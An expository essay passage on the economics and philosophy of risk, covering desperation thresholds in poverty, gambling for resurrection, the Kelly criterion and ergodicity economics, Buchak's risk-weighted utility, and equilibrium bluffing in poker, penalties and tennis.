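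Some animals may avoid variable food because of how they perceive amounts. If an animal judges food by ratios, the step from one seed to five seems larger than that from five to nine, so a steady five looks better than an equal chance of one or nine. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) tested this with sugar solutions of different strengths. When the averages were equal, 91% of ants chose the steady solution, and 75% still chose it when the variable one was about 45% stronger on average. The ants lost this preference when the researchers matched the two options by ratio, with a steady strength of 0.3 against an equal chance of 0.1 or 0.9.

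The ants' caution is hard to explain as protection against starvation, because a colony pools its food and one worker's bad trip hardly matters. But judging by ratios can't explain why juncos and lizards switch to variable food when their energy runs low. The energy budget rule probably describes some animals near starvation, especially the small birds for which Stephens devised it, but it is a poor general guide to how hungry animals behave.

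### The desperation threshold

Findings on human poverty conflict in a similar way. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) cites a study of 17,000 Swedes in which poorer people put less of their savings into risky assets. It contrasts this with spending on US state lotteries. Adults in the poorest 1% of zip codes spend about $600 a year on tickets, four times as much as those in the richest 1%, although a ticket returns only about 70 cents on the dollar.

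The desperation threshold model could account for both. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) starts from the fact that people often can't meet a basic need in part. For example, a landlord can evict a tenant who has paid 90% of the rent. An extra dollar is therefore worth little to someone who will still be far short of her basic needs, a lot to someone who needs just that dollar to meet them, and little again to someone who has already met them. On a graph, utility forms an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep around the threshold and flatter above it.

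Someone just above the steep part of the utility curve could lose far more utility from a setback than she could gain from an equal windfall, so she should refuse even some bets that make money on average. Someone just below it would lose little utility from a setback but could gain a lot from a windfall, so she should accept some bets that lose money on average. Both choices maximise expected utility, so they can be explained without assuming that either person enjoys risk or misjudges the odds.

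In an earlier test of the model, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, used the function

U(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + x/50,

where x is the distance from the threshold and the second term applies only when x is positive. Suppose one unit of x is €100 and a person can have either a 50% chance of €800 or a smaller sum for certain. If she is €600 below the threshold, she should hold out for a certain payment of about €585, because €400 would leave her short and €800 would not. If she is exactly at the threshold, she should settle for about €140, which is enough to make her fairly secure. If she is €2,000 above it, she should want €400, the gamble's average value.

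Under the desperation threshold model, people who can barely cover their needs should be the most cautious of all, but a small loss could lead them to take big risks. A pay rise that lifts someone just over the threshold should make her more careful. Risk-taking should also vary more among poor people than among rich people, and more from month to month for each poor person, because small differences in income or rent put them on opposite sides of the threshold. The claim that poverty causes recklessness implies instead that people take more risks the poorer they get.

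### Testing the model on people

Nearly all laboratory experiments support the model. Typically, participants must collect a minimum number of points to earn money, and they choose the riskier option more often when the safe one won't reach that minimum. Mishra and colleagues (2012) also varied whether they described the choices as gains or losses, since people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss. Du Buisson de Courson reports that the description affected participants' choices, but considerably less than whether they were on course to meet their need. These experiments show that people can respond sensibly to a threshold set by a researcher, but they are much weaker evidence that such thresholds drive decisions about work, debt or crime.

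For the 2025 test, de Courson and colleagues used monthly surveys of 232 adults in France and 240 in the UK over 12 months. Participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose from €100 to €700. The researchers measured resources objectively by comparing household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. They also measured resources subjectively by asking participants how likely they thought they were to become destitute or to lose suitable housing or work.

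The model predicts a V shape, with risk-taking falling as resources fall and then rising again at the very bottom. A statistical model made of two straight lines showed this V for subjective resources, with both slopes significant. But only 3.9% of the observations fell below the turning point, and a smooth curve did not fit significantly better than a single straight line. For objective resources, risk-taking did not rise significantly at the bottom.

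There was clearer evidence that respondents with the fewest resources made more extreme choices in both directions. Across all responses, 17.4% refused every gamble and 6% accepted more than four, which meant preferring the gamble to a certain €500 or more. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest subjective resources, those shares were 23.7% and 12%. Among the 5% with the lowest objective resources, they were 34.7% and 8.4%, although the second increase was not statistically significant. The variance in risk-taking was 37% to 44% higher in these groups than in the full sample.

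### Stress, selection and error

A survival threshold is not the only possible explanation for more extreme choices among the poor. People who gamble heavily may become poor because they lose, and very cautious people may become poor because they pass up good opportunities, so both would end up at the bottom even if poverty did not affect their choices. De Courson and colleagues reply that participants' willingness to take risks was only moderately stable over the year, so risk-taking was not just a fixed trait. They also found earlier that people took fewer risks in months when their objective resources fell. This is some evidence that money affects caution, but it does not show that desperate people start to gamble.

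Stress could also produce part of the pattern. A person who is panicking for another reason might both view her finances more pessimistically and be more willing to gamble. The V shape came from the subjective measure, which is especially vulnerable to this problem.

Error could also explain the extreme answers, since confused or careless people might answer at random. However, poorer participants were no more inconsistent in their choices between gambles, which counts against this explanation. Answers about waiting for money provided a second test, because careless people should more often appear both very impatient and very patient. As predicted, participants with low subjective resources were more often very impatient but not more often very patient. Those with low objective resources gave somewhat more answers of both kinds, so error is harder to rule out for that measure.

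Sudden changes in people's resources offer better evidence about whether having less causes people to take more risk. After an unexpected flood in Australia, Page and colleagues (2014) found that homeowners with large losses took more risk in a gambling task than neighbours whose houses stood just above the waterline. Akesaka and colleagues (2023) found that Americans and Japanese who depended on a monthly payment became more willing to take risks as payday approached, although Carvalho and colleagues (2016) found no such change in low-income Americans. The payday result is also hard to explain with the model, because the hypothetical gambles had lifelong consequences, and being short of money for a few days should hardly affect a rational choice about those. Du Buisson de Courson suggests that running short puts people in a risk-taking frame of mind that spreads to unrelated decisions, but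 this is hard to distinguish from an effect of stress.

The model is also hard to test because it allows a loss to make people either bolder or more cautious, depending on where they started. A convincing test would have to specify each person's threshold in advance, for example as the rent they owe, and then give people cash grants of random sizes. If the model is right, a grant that just covers the rent should make a person very cautious, and a much larger one should make them willing to take good risks again. If only relief from stress mattered, there would be no particular reason to expect this reversal.

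### Gambling for resurrection

A person can also have little left to lose because someone else will bear any further loss. Economists call the resulting risk-taking gambling for resurrection, and the standard example is an insolvent bank.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has assets of $95 million. If it closes now, its owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurer pays the missing $5 million. The owners could instead put everything into a property scheme with a 25% chance of raising the assets to $120 million and a 75% chance of cutting them to $70 million. The scheme loses $12.5 million on average. But the owners keep $20 million if it works and lose nothing more if it fails, so their expected gain is $5 million. The insurer's expected payout rises from $5 million to $22.5 million.

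The bet is instrumentally rational for owners who care only about their own money, but terrible for the public. The starving bird's gamble is different because the bird has nothing more to lose and passes no losses on to others, whereas the owners avoid further losses only because the insurer pays them. Regulators can remove the temptation by closing a bank before its owners' stake is gone, since owners with money at risk have a reason to be careful.

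In the 1980s, US regulators allowed many insolvent savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, to stay open, and some moved into much riskier lending. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) estimates that the crisis cost about $153 billion, including about $124 billion paid by taxpayers. Gambling caused only part of this. High interest rates had already ruined many associations, and *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) argues that some owners were taking money out of firms they expected to fail, not betting on a recovery.

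Political leaders can face similar incentives in war. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model a leader who expects to lose office if he ends a war on poor terms. Fighting on may be bad for the country on average, but victory could keep him in office, and a heavier defeat would remove him from an office he already expects to lose. Goemans took the argument further in *War and Punishment* (2000), arguing that Germany's leaders in the First World War did not lower their war aims as their prospects worsened because they expected severe punishment at home even for a moderate defeat.

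This motive is hard to prove in a particular case, because a leader who fights on may sincerely but mistakenly expect to win. His response to an offer of safe retirement would help show why he is fighting, since a leader fighting mainly to protect himself has a strong reason to accept and one who is confident of victory has much less.

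## Repeated gambles and attitudes to risk

Refusing a bet with a positive average return can be as sensible as taking one with a negative average return. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) describes a bet on a fair coin that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. She stakes all her wealth on each toss, and her average gain is 5% a round.

After two rounds, $100 has become $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, but the player has lost money in three of the four cases. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long series about half the tosses land heads, so the player's wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round (a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949).

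After 100 rounds, players have $13,150 on average, but the median player has 52 cents and only 14% of players are ahead. More than half of that average comes from players who get at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000.

The losses come from compounding. If the player staked a fixed $100 each time, winning $50 or losing $40, her results would add up instead of multiplying. After 100 rounds she would typically be $500 ahead, which is also the average result, and she would have an 86% chance of a profit. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that real wealth usually behaves more like the compounding gamble.

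### The Kelly stake

The coin becomes worth tossing if the player can expose only part of her wealth to it. If she stakes a share f, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Her long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

G(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

The growth rate peaks where 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 0.25. The typical growth factor is then √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006, a gain of 0.6% a round. Choosing f to maximize the growth rate is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, the Bell Labs researcher who published it in 1956.

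| Share staked | Average gain per round | Typical gain per round | Average of $100 after 100 rounds | Median | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | $346 | $186 | 69% |
| 12.5% | 0.63% | 0.47% | $186 | $159 | 82% |

Staking twice the Kelly share removes all the growth, while staking half of it keeps three quarters of the growth. Many gamblers and investors therefore bet less than the full Kelly share, which also protects them if they have overestimated their odds.

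Bettors who use the Kelly stake can still lose almost everything. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the criterion but reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet with a 14% advantage. Kelly bettors who started with $1,000 finished with a median of $17,269, and 87% of them made money, but the unluckiest had $18 left. Of those who bet half the Kelly stake, 95% made money and the worst result was $145, but the median was lower, at $8,043.

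The Kelly stake's advantage over other stakes can also take a long time to appear. With Peters's coin, a Kelly bettor has a 62% chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor after 100 rounds, and that chance reaches 95% after about 3,500 rounds.

Training an AI system to raise its average reward can lead it to overbet. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents trained on this coin game with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts behaviour to raise that average. The agents' wealth shrank, though less than that of a player who stakes everything.

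### Whether growth is the right aim

Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, and Peters argues that economists have wrongly assumed that it is. He says an expected value averages over copies of a person in parallel universes, whose winnings she can't share. In his alternative, which he calls ergodicity economics, people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time.

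*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that for compounding bets, maximising the long-run growth of wealth amounts to maximising its expected logarithm. For bets that add up, the growth-maximiser instead behaves like someone who values every dollar equally. The same person can therefore look more cautious with compounding bets than with additive ones, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

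The economist Paul Samuelson had attacked the growth standard decades earlier, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in Samuelson, 2011). He grants that someone who maximises growth will almost certainly end up richer than someone using a different rule. But he denies that this makes maximising growth best for everyone, because the rare cases in which she ends up poorer may matter more than the common ones.

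A player whose utility is the square root of her wealth should stake half her wealth in every round, however many remain. She breaks even in a typical run, but she values 100 rounds at this stake as much as a guaranteed $346 for each $100 she starts with, compared with $254 at the Kelly stake. A more cautious player, whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, should stake about 12.5%. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything.

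Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain these differences in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They show that, for a common family of utility functions, a long-term investor should bet like a Kelly investor who expects an unusual run of luck. The square-root player bets the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads 55.6% of the time, and the cautious player bets the Kelly stake for one that lands heads 47.2% of the time. Both know that the coin is fair, but their choices depend on rare runs because those runs greatly affect their expected utility.

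Kelly's defenders are right that someone who follows his rule will almost surely end up with more wealth than someone using a rival strategy, given enough bets, but Samuelson is also right that not everyone has this aim. Ziemba concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct, but defends the rule as useful in practice to people who want growth.

Peters is right that average wealth is a bad guide for one person who keeps reinvesting. But he is wrong that expected utility theory contains the same mistake. Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't have to believe that she will receive the average, or that her wealth will follow it over time. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, the theory already implies that she should refuse to stake everything on the coin.

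Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows how restrictive the growth standard is. In a standard investment model, it requires everyone to put the share (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth into stocks, where μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the safe return and σ is the volatility of stocks. If stocks return five percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the share is 125%, so under this standard even a risk-averse investor should borrow to buy more stocks. Expected utility theory divides this share by the investor's risk aversion, so an investor with a risk aversion of 2.5 should put 50% of her wealth into stocks. The two theories give the same share only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

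Toda's title goes too far, since he accepts that the growth rule makes a testable prediction about investment. Researchers in Copenhagen have tested the rule in the laboratory. They gave people about $150 and had them choose 312 times between gambles for fixed sums, then 312 times between gambles for percentages of their wealth. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports that participants were more cautious when the gambles were for percentages, and came close to maximising growth.

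Expected utility theory can accommodate such a result, although Peters thought it would count against the theory. Someone who cares about her final wealth and plans ahead may take more risk when the gambles are for fixed sums, because wins and losses partly cancel over many rounds. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to compounding than that they ought to want growth.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

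In all these examples, expected utility theory explains caution by how much an extra dollar matters. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks there is another reason for caution. Her *Risk and Tradeoffs* compares Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, with Bob, who values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of getting something. Both prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Expected utility theory has to treat Bob as if he valued the second $50 less, which he doesn't.

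Buchak argues that Bob's caution is a matter of instrumental rationality. Once his utilities and probabilities are settled, he must still decide how much security to trade for a chance of a better result. She thinks people can reasonably make this trade-off in different ways, whereas expected utility theory requires everyone to make it in the same way.

For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is

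REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements over the worst case count for less than their probability. For Bob, with utility equal to money, the coin flip is then worth 0 + (½)² × 100 = $25. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

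The formula's best-known application is to a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the first, a person chooses between L1, a 10% chance of $5 million, and L2, an 11% chance of $1 million. In the second, she chooses between L3, which has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and L4, a certain $1 million. Many people choose L1 and L4.

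No utility function can make both choices maximise expected utility. L3 and L4 are L1 and L2 with an 89% chance of $1 million in place of an 89% chance of nothing. This change adds the same expected utility to both options, so it can't reverse their order. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) uses r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million in the example.

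| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.0200 |
| L2 | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| L3 | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| L4 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

The weighting favours L1 and L4, because losing the last 1% of certainty costs much more than losing 1% from a small chance.

Buchak's other argument uses Matthew Rabin's proof about small bets. Rabin showed that if risk-averse expected-utility maximisers would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whatever their wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Almost nobody is that cautious. On Buchak's theory, a person with utility equal to money and r(p) = p² refuses the small bet but accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

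People may still make the Allais choices for worse reasons. The philosopher James Joyce attributes them to an irrational tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, both measured from a starting point that shifts. Buchak cites a study by Oliver (2003) in which 14 of 38 people made the equivalent choices about health. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons like hers, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three mixed them. The sample is tiny, but Buchak needs to claim only that her kind of reason is coherent, not that it explains most people's choices.

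### Plans, information and long runs

The most important objections concern what happens when someone with these preferences makes several choices. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed presents the Allais gambles as a draw from the numbers 1 to 100. Suppose numbers 12 to 100 pay $1 million whatever the player does. On numbers 1 to 11, she can either take $1 million or trade it for a gamble that pays $5 million on 2 to 11 and nothing on 1.

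Before the draw, she prefers never to trade, because that gives her L4. But if someone tells her that the number is 11 or lower, the gamble gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she trades. If she will always trade after hearing this, she has L3, which she likes less than L4. She should therefore be willing to pay a little not to be told, even though she could ignore the news. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information that affects only her own choice.

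Buchak accepts that her theory can recommend refusing free information. She defends this by arguing that evidence can mislead, so acting on it carries its own risk. In this example, the news would lead the player to risk ending up with nothing if number 1 comes up. But the player considers that risk worth taking when she trades, so only someone who gives priority to her earlier preference will find the defence persuasive.

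Joyce gives an example in which an agent misses a sure gain by judging two offers separately. Jacob has utility equal to money and r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3. Another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for the bet, and he would want at least 51 cents to sell it without already owning it. He therefore rejects both offers when he judges them separately, though accepting both would earn him a certain 40 cents.

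Buchak replies that Jacob should judge the offers together. If he expects both, he will plan to accept both, and once he holds the first bet he will gladly sell it for 50 cents. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he never knowingly turns down a sure gain. This is a good answer for Jacob, who still wants to finish his plan when the time comes, but it doesn't help the player with the numbered draw, who no longer wants to follow hers.

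Another objection is that risk weighting may hardly matter over a lifetime of choices if bets are judged together. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described offering colleagues an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One refused a single bet but said he would take a hundred. Samuelson proved that this was inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would also refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Ross (1999) showed that expected-utility maximisers nevertheless commonly accept long series of good bets.

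Buchak's formula easily accounts for the colleague's choices. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, one bet is worth −$25 to him, but a hundred together are worth about $4,150. That is fairly close to their expected total gain of $5,000, which is what they would be worth to someone who ignores risk, and the two values get proportionally closer as the series grows. If most choices are like this, her theory's recommendations will usually be similar to the standard one's.

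Buchak can accept this result, since she wants people to consider each bet alongside the others they expect to face. But it holds only if the bets are largely independent and their gains and losses add rather than compound. If the same man staked $100 on Peters's coin and left everything in play for 100 rounds, the prospect would be worth about $22 to him, compared with an average final amount of $13,150. The result also doesn't cover choices such as a career or a dangerous operation, which people don't face a hundred times.

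### Which choices are defensible

The verdict on a bet depends on which standard the agent uses, as the coin and the Allais choices show.

| Standard | Stake everything on the coin once? | Best share to stake | Can L1 and L4 both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average money | Yes | 100% | No |
| Long-run growth | No | 25% | No |
| Expected utility | Depends on the utility function | 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% in the examples above | No |
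| Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² | No, unless extra dollars matter more and more | 0% on the same condition | Yes, for some utilities |

Staking everything on every toss is defensible only for someone who cares enough about a tiny chance of a vast fortune to accept near-certain ruin. Few people do, so for most people it is a mistake by their own standards. Someone who wants growth should stake a quarter of her money, or less if she has more to fear from losses. Buchak's theory permits her to refuse the coin altogether, but refusal is harder to justify under expected utility when she can make the stake as small as she likes, because a small enough share of a favourable bet carries very little risk relative to its average gain.

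Her case is strongest for a single large choice that the agent will not get to revise, because the objections about changing plans do not arise and no long series of choices will average out the result. When new information arrives between choices, an agent who is extra cautious about the worst case can lose something by their own standards, and has to decide whether the security is worth the loss.

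## Bluffing and deliberate unpredictability

Occasional bluffs keep a poker player's opponents calling her strong hands. She needs to bluff at a rate that opponents can't exploit even if they know it.

A game with a single bet is enough to find that rate. The pot holds $100, and the bettor's hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. Only she knows which. She can bet $100 or not bet, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, the caller can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in $100 of his own, and then the better hand takes everything. The $100 already in the pot belongs to neither player, so it counts as winnings for whoever gets it. She should always bet an unbeatable hand, since she wins the pot either way and gains another $100 if he calls.

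The caller risks $100 to win $200, which is the pot plus her bet. If a share q of her bets are bluffs, a call earns him

200q − 100(1 − q),

which is zero when q = 1/3. If she bluffs less than that, he should always fold, and if she bluffs more, he should always call. She gets unbeatable and worthless hands equally often, so to make a third of her bets bluffs she must bluff with half of her worthless hands.

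A bluff wins her $100 if he folds and loses her $100 if he calls. If he calls with probability c, it earns her

100(1 − c) − 100c,

which is zero when c = 1/2. So he should call half the time.

At these rates, a bluff earns nothing on average, the same as giving up. But her unbeatable hands now earn $100 when he folds and $200 when he calls, an average of $150. Half her hands are unbeatable, so she averages $75 overall. If she never bluffed, he would always fold to her bets and she would average $50.

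| Share of worthless hands she bluffs | Her average if he always folds | Her average if he always calls | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| 25% | $62.50 | $87.50 | $62.50 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 75% | $87.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| 100% | $100 | $50 | $50 |

The bluffer's plan works even if her opponent knows it, so she doesn't have to seem irrational, as someone feigning madness does. Harford (2006), in *The poker machine*, gives an example of how bluffs help strong hands. In the final of the 1972 World Series of Poker, Amarillo Slim had bluffed so often that when he bet all his chips on a full house, a very strong hand, his opponent called and lost.

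### Bigger bets and later rounds

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve the same game for any pot P, any bet b and any probability w that the bettor's hand is unbeatable:

- Bluffs should make up b/(P + 2b) of her bets.
- She should bluff with w/(1 − w) × b/(P + b) of her worthless hands.
- He should call with probability P/(P + b).
- She then averages wP(P + 2b)/(P + b).

These formulas apply when w is below (P + b)/(P + 2b), which is two thirds for a pot-sized bet. If her hand is unbeatable more often than that, she should bet every time and he should always fold.

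If a poker player is equally likely to have a good or bad hand and the pot is $100, a $50 bet should be a bluff 25% of the time, and her opponent should call it two thirds of the time. A $200 bet should be a bluff 40% of the time, and he should call it a third of the time. She averages about $67 with the smaller bet and $83 with the larger one, so she should bet as much as the rules allow. She should also bet the same amount with good and bad hands, since otherwise the size of her bet could reveal which she has.

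In poker, how often a player should bluff depends on how often she has an unbeatable hand, but how often her opponent should call does not. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a player who appears to have a winning hand 25% of the time. With a pot-sized bet, she should bluff with a sixth of her other hands, and her opponent should still call half the time.

A second round of betting makes early bluffs much more common. Suppose this player can make another pot-sized bet if he calls the first. She should bluff on the first bet with five twelfths of her worthless hands and, if he calls, bet again with two fifths of those. About 56% of her first bets are then bluffs, compared with a third of her second bets. Her average rises from $37.50 to $56.25, because anyone who calls the first bet may have to pay again to see her hand.

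In real games, players rarely agree on the chance that someone has a winning hand, and they may reveal information through their behavior. The exact frequencies are therefore useful for understanding how good play is structured, but not for deciding how to play a particular hand.

### Von Neumann's game and Kuhn's three cards

The mathematician John von Neumann analysed bluffing in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In his game, two players each put in $1 and get a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. The first player can bet or check (compare the numbers immediately without betting). If the first player bets, the second can call or fold.

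Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve the game for a pot-sized bet of $2. The first player should bet with any number above 7/9 or below 1/9, so a third of the bets are again bluffs. The second player should call with any number above 5/9.

The first player bluffs with her worst numbers because her middling ones are worth more when she checks. If she checks and the players compare numbers, a 0.5 beats half of her opponent's possible numbers, but a 0.05 almost never wins. In an earlier game by the French mathematician Émile Borel, a player who didn't bet had to fold, so a middling number was worth nothing without a bet. Ferguson and Ferguson show that the first player in that game should bluff with the best of her losing numbers, to profit from opponents who call with numbers that are too weak.

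Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) describes a game in which both players can bluff. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in $1 and gets one card. The first player then bets $1 or checks. If he bets, the second player calls or folds. If he checks, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins. The second player can instead bet $1, and the first player then calls or folds.

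*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker programs, expresses the solution in terms of α, which can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α, never calls | Bets with probability 1/3 after a check, never calls |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3 | Checks after a check, calls a bet with probability 1/3 |
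| King | Bets with probability 3α, otherwise checks and calls any bet | Always bets after a check and always calls |

The ratios from the one-bet game still hold. Suppose the first player has checked a queen and the second player bets. He is equally likely to hold a jack or a king, but he bets with every king and only a third of his jacks, so his bet is a bluff a quarter of the time. She must pay $1 to win $3, so a call earns ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 on average.

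In Kuhn's game, the first player also deceives by sometimes checking a king to invite a bet. She can even play well without ever betting a jack (α = 0). She then checks every card, so the second player has to allow for the possibility that she holds a king. Whichever α she chooses, she loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand, which Kuhn attributes to having to act first.

Whether a player should bluff also depends on the stakes. Kuhn shows that if the bet is larger than the opening payment but less than twice as large, the first player should never bluff. If it is exactly twice as large, neither player should. So an equilibrium doesn't always include bluffs, and it is a mistake to bluff in every game just because good players bluff.

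### When to exploit an opponent

In the one-bet game, the equilibrium plan earns the bettor $75 whether the caller is good or bad. If he calls too often, she can earn more by deviating from it. Suppose he calls 70% of the time. Each bluff then loses $40 on average, so she should stop bluffing. Her unbeatable hands earn $170, and her overall average rises to $85. If he calls only 30% of the time, each bluff gains $40 on average, so she should bluff with every worthless hand, which also earns her $85 overall. The poker magazine Card Player likewise advises bluffing less against frequent callers and more against frequent folders.

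If she departs from equilibrium, her opponent can exploit her in return. If she stops bluffing and he notices, he will always fold and her average will fall to $50. She gains $10 if he keeps calling too often and loses $25 if he adjusts fully, so she should stop bluffing only if she is at least 71% sure that he won't adjust. She can often be that sure about a stranger who calls everything, but seldom about a professional.

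An equilibrium player can sometimes profit from a weak opponent without departing from her plan. In von Neumann's game, for example, someone who bluffs with middling numbers loses money to an opponent who plays the best equilibrium strategy. Real poker players have many chances to make this kind of mistake. The one-bet game is unusual because a caller who calls too often loses nothing extra against the equilibrium plan.

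### Why an indifferent player should randomise

Against an opponent who calls half the time, bluffing with a worthless hand earns the bettor the same as giving up. So if she considers only the hand she is playing, she has no reason to stick to bluffing with exactly half of her worthless hands.

But she may have to choose a plan without knowing how often he will call. Bluffing at random with half her worthless hands guarantees her an average of $75, while always bluffing and never bluffing each guarantee only $50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended such mixed strategies as protection against an opponent who discovers the plan. Randomising matters because any fixed pattern, such as bluffing with every second worthless hand, would let an observant caller work out when to call.

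This defence is weaker if she is confident that she knows how often he calls, because she can then choose whatever does best against that rate. John Harsanyi's *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973) gives another explanation that doesn't require anyone to randomise deliberately. Suppose her mood makes a bluff worth a few cents more to her on some days and a few cents less on others, and he can't tell which kind of day it is. She bluffs only on the days when it is worth more. If those are half the days, he faces the same odds as if she had tossed a coin, but she has a reason for every choice.

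Harsanyi shows how purposeful choices can look random to an opponent, but not how players find the right frequencies. Opponents' responses can partly push players toward them. If the bettor starts bluffing with only 40% of her worthless hands, the caller does better by folding every time, and once he does that, she does better by bluffing more. Evidence from actual play is needed to tell whether real players end up near equilibrium.

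### Penalty kicks

A football penalty is a natural test because the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 penalties. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of course slides, reduce his results to two directions:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
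|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% score | 95% score |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% score | 70% score |

If the goalkeeper goes left with probability g, the kicker does equally well on both sides when

0.58g + 0.95(1 − g) = 0.93g + 0.70(1 − g),

which gives g = 0.42. The same calculation for the goalkeeper implies that kickers should shoot left 38% of the time. In the data, goalkeepers went left 42% of the time and kickers shot left 40% of the time.

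This match is impressive, but averages can conceal predictable individuals. If half of all kickers always shot left and the rest always shot right, the total would look random even though every kicker was predictable. Palacios-Huerta therefore examined 22 kickers individually and found that scoring rates on the two sides differed significantly for only two of them. However, the 22 kickers faced many different goalkeepers, so their kicks were not repetitions of the same game.

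Small departures from equilibrium also reduce a player's success only slightly, which makes them hard to detect and gives players little reason to correct them. At the rates in the table, a kicker in equilibrium scores about 80% of the time. A kicker who shot left half the time would still score about 76%, even if every goalkeeper knew this and responded perfectly.

In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) avoided the problem of changing opponents by having junior footballers play the same opponents repeatedly. The results were consistent with equilibrium, so players may not need a professional career to learn to mix their strategies well in a familiar game.

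### Tennis serves

Tennis provides many more observations of the same two players. If a server wins more points by serving left than right, the receiver is leaving the left side too open, so in equilibrium both directions should win equally often. The server's choices should also be unpredictable from one point to the next.

Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), analysed ten tennis matches and divided the points into 40 comparable sets. Win rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly in only one set, fewer than the two expected by chance. But players switched direction too often for their choices to be truly random, a common mistake among people trying to be unpredictable.

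The samples were too small to detect even large differences. At Wimbledon in 1982, Jimmy Connors won 16 of 32 points (50%) when he served to the left from one side of the court and 32 of 46 (70%) when he served to the right. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level.

In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly 500,000 tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches. Even in a sample this large, men's win rates were statistically indistinguishable between serve directions, as equilibrium theory predicts. Women's win rates fitted the theory less well, mainly when the receiver was lower ranked. The order of serve directions had some pattern for both men and women, but less for higher-ranked men.

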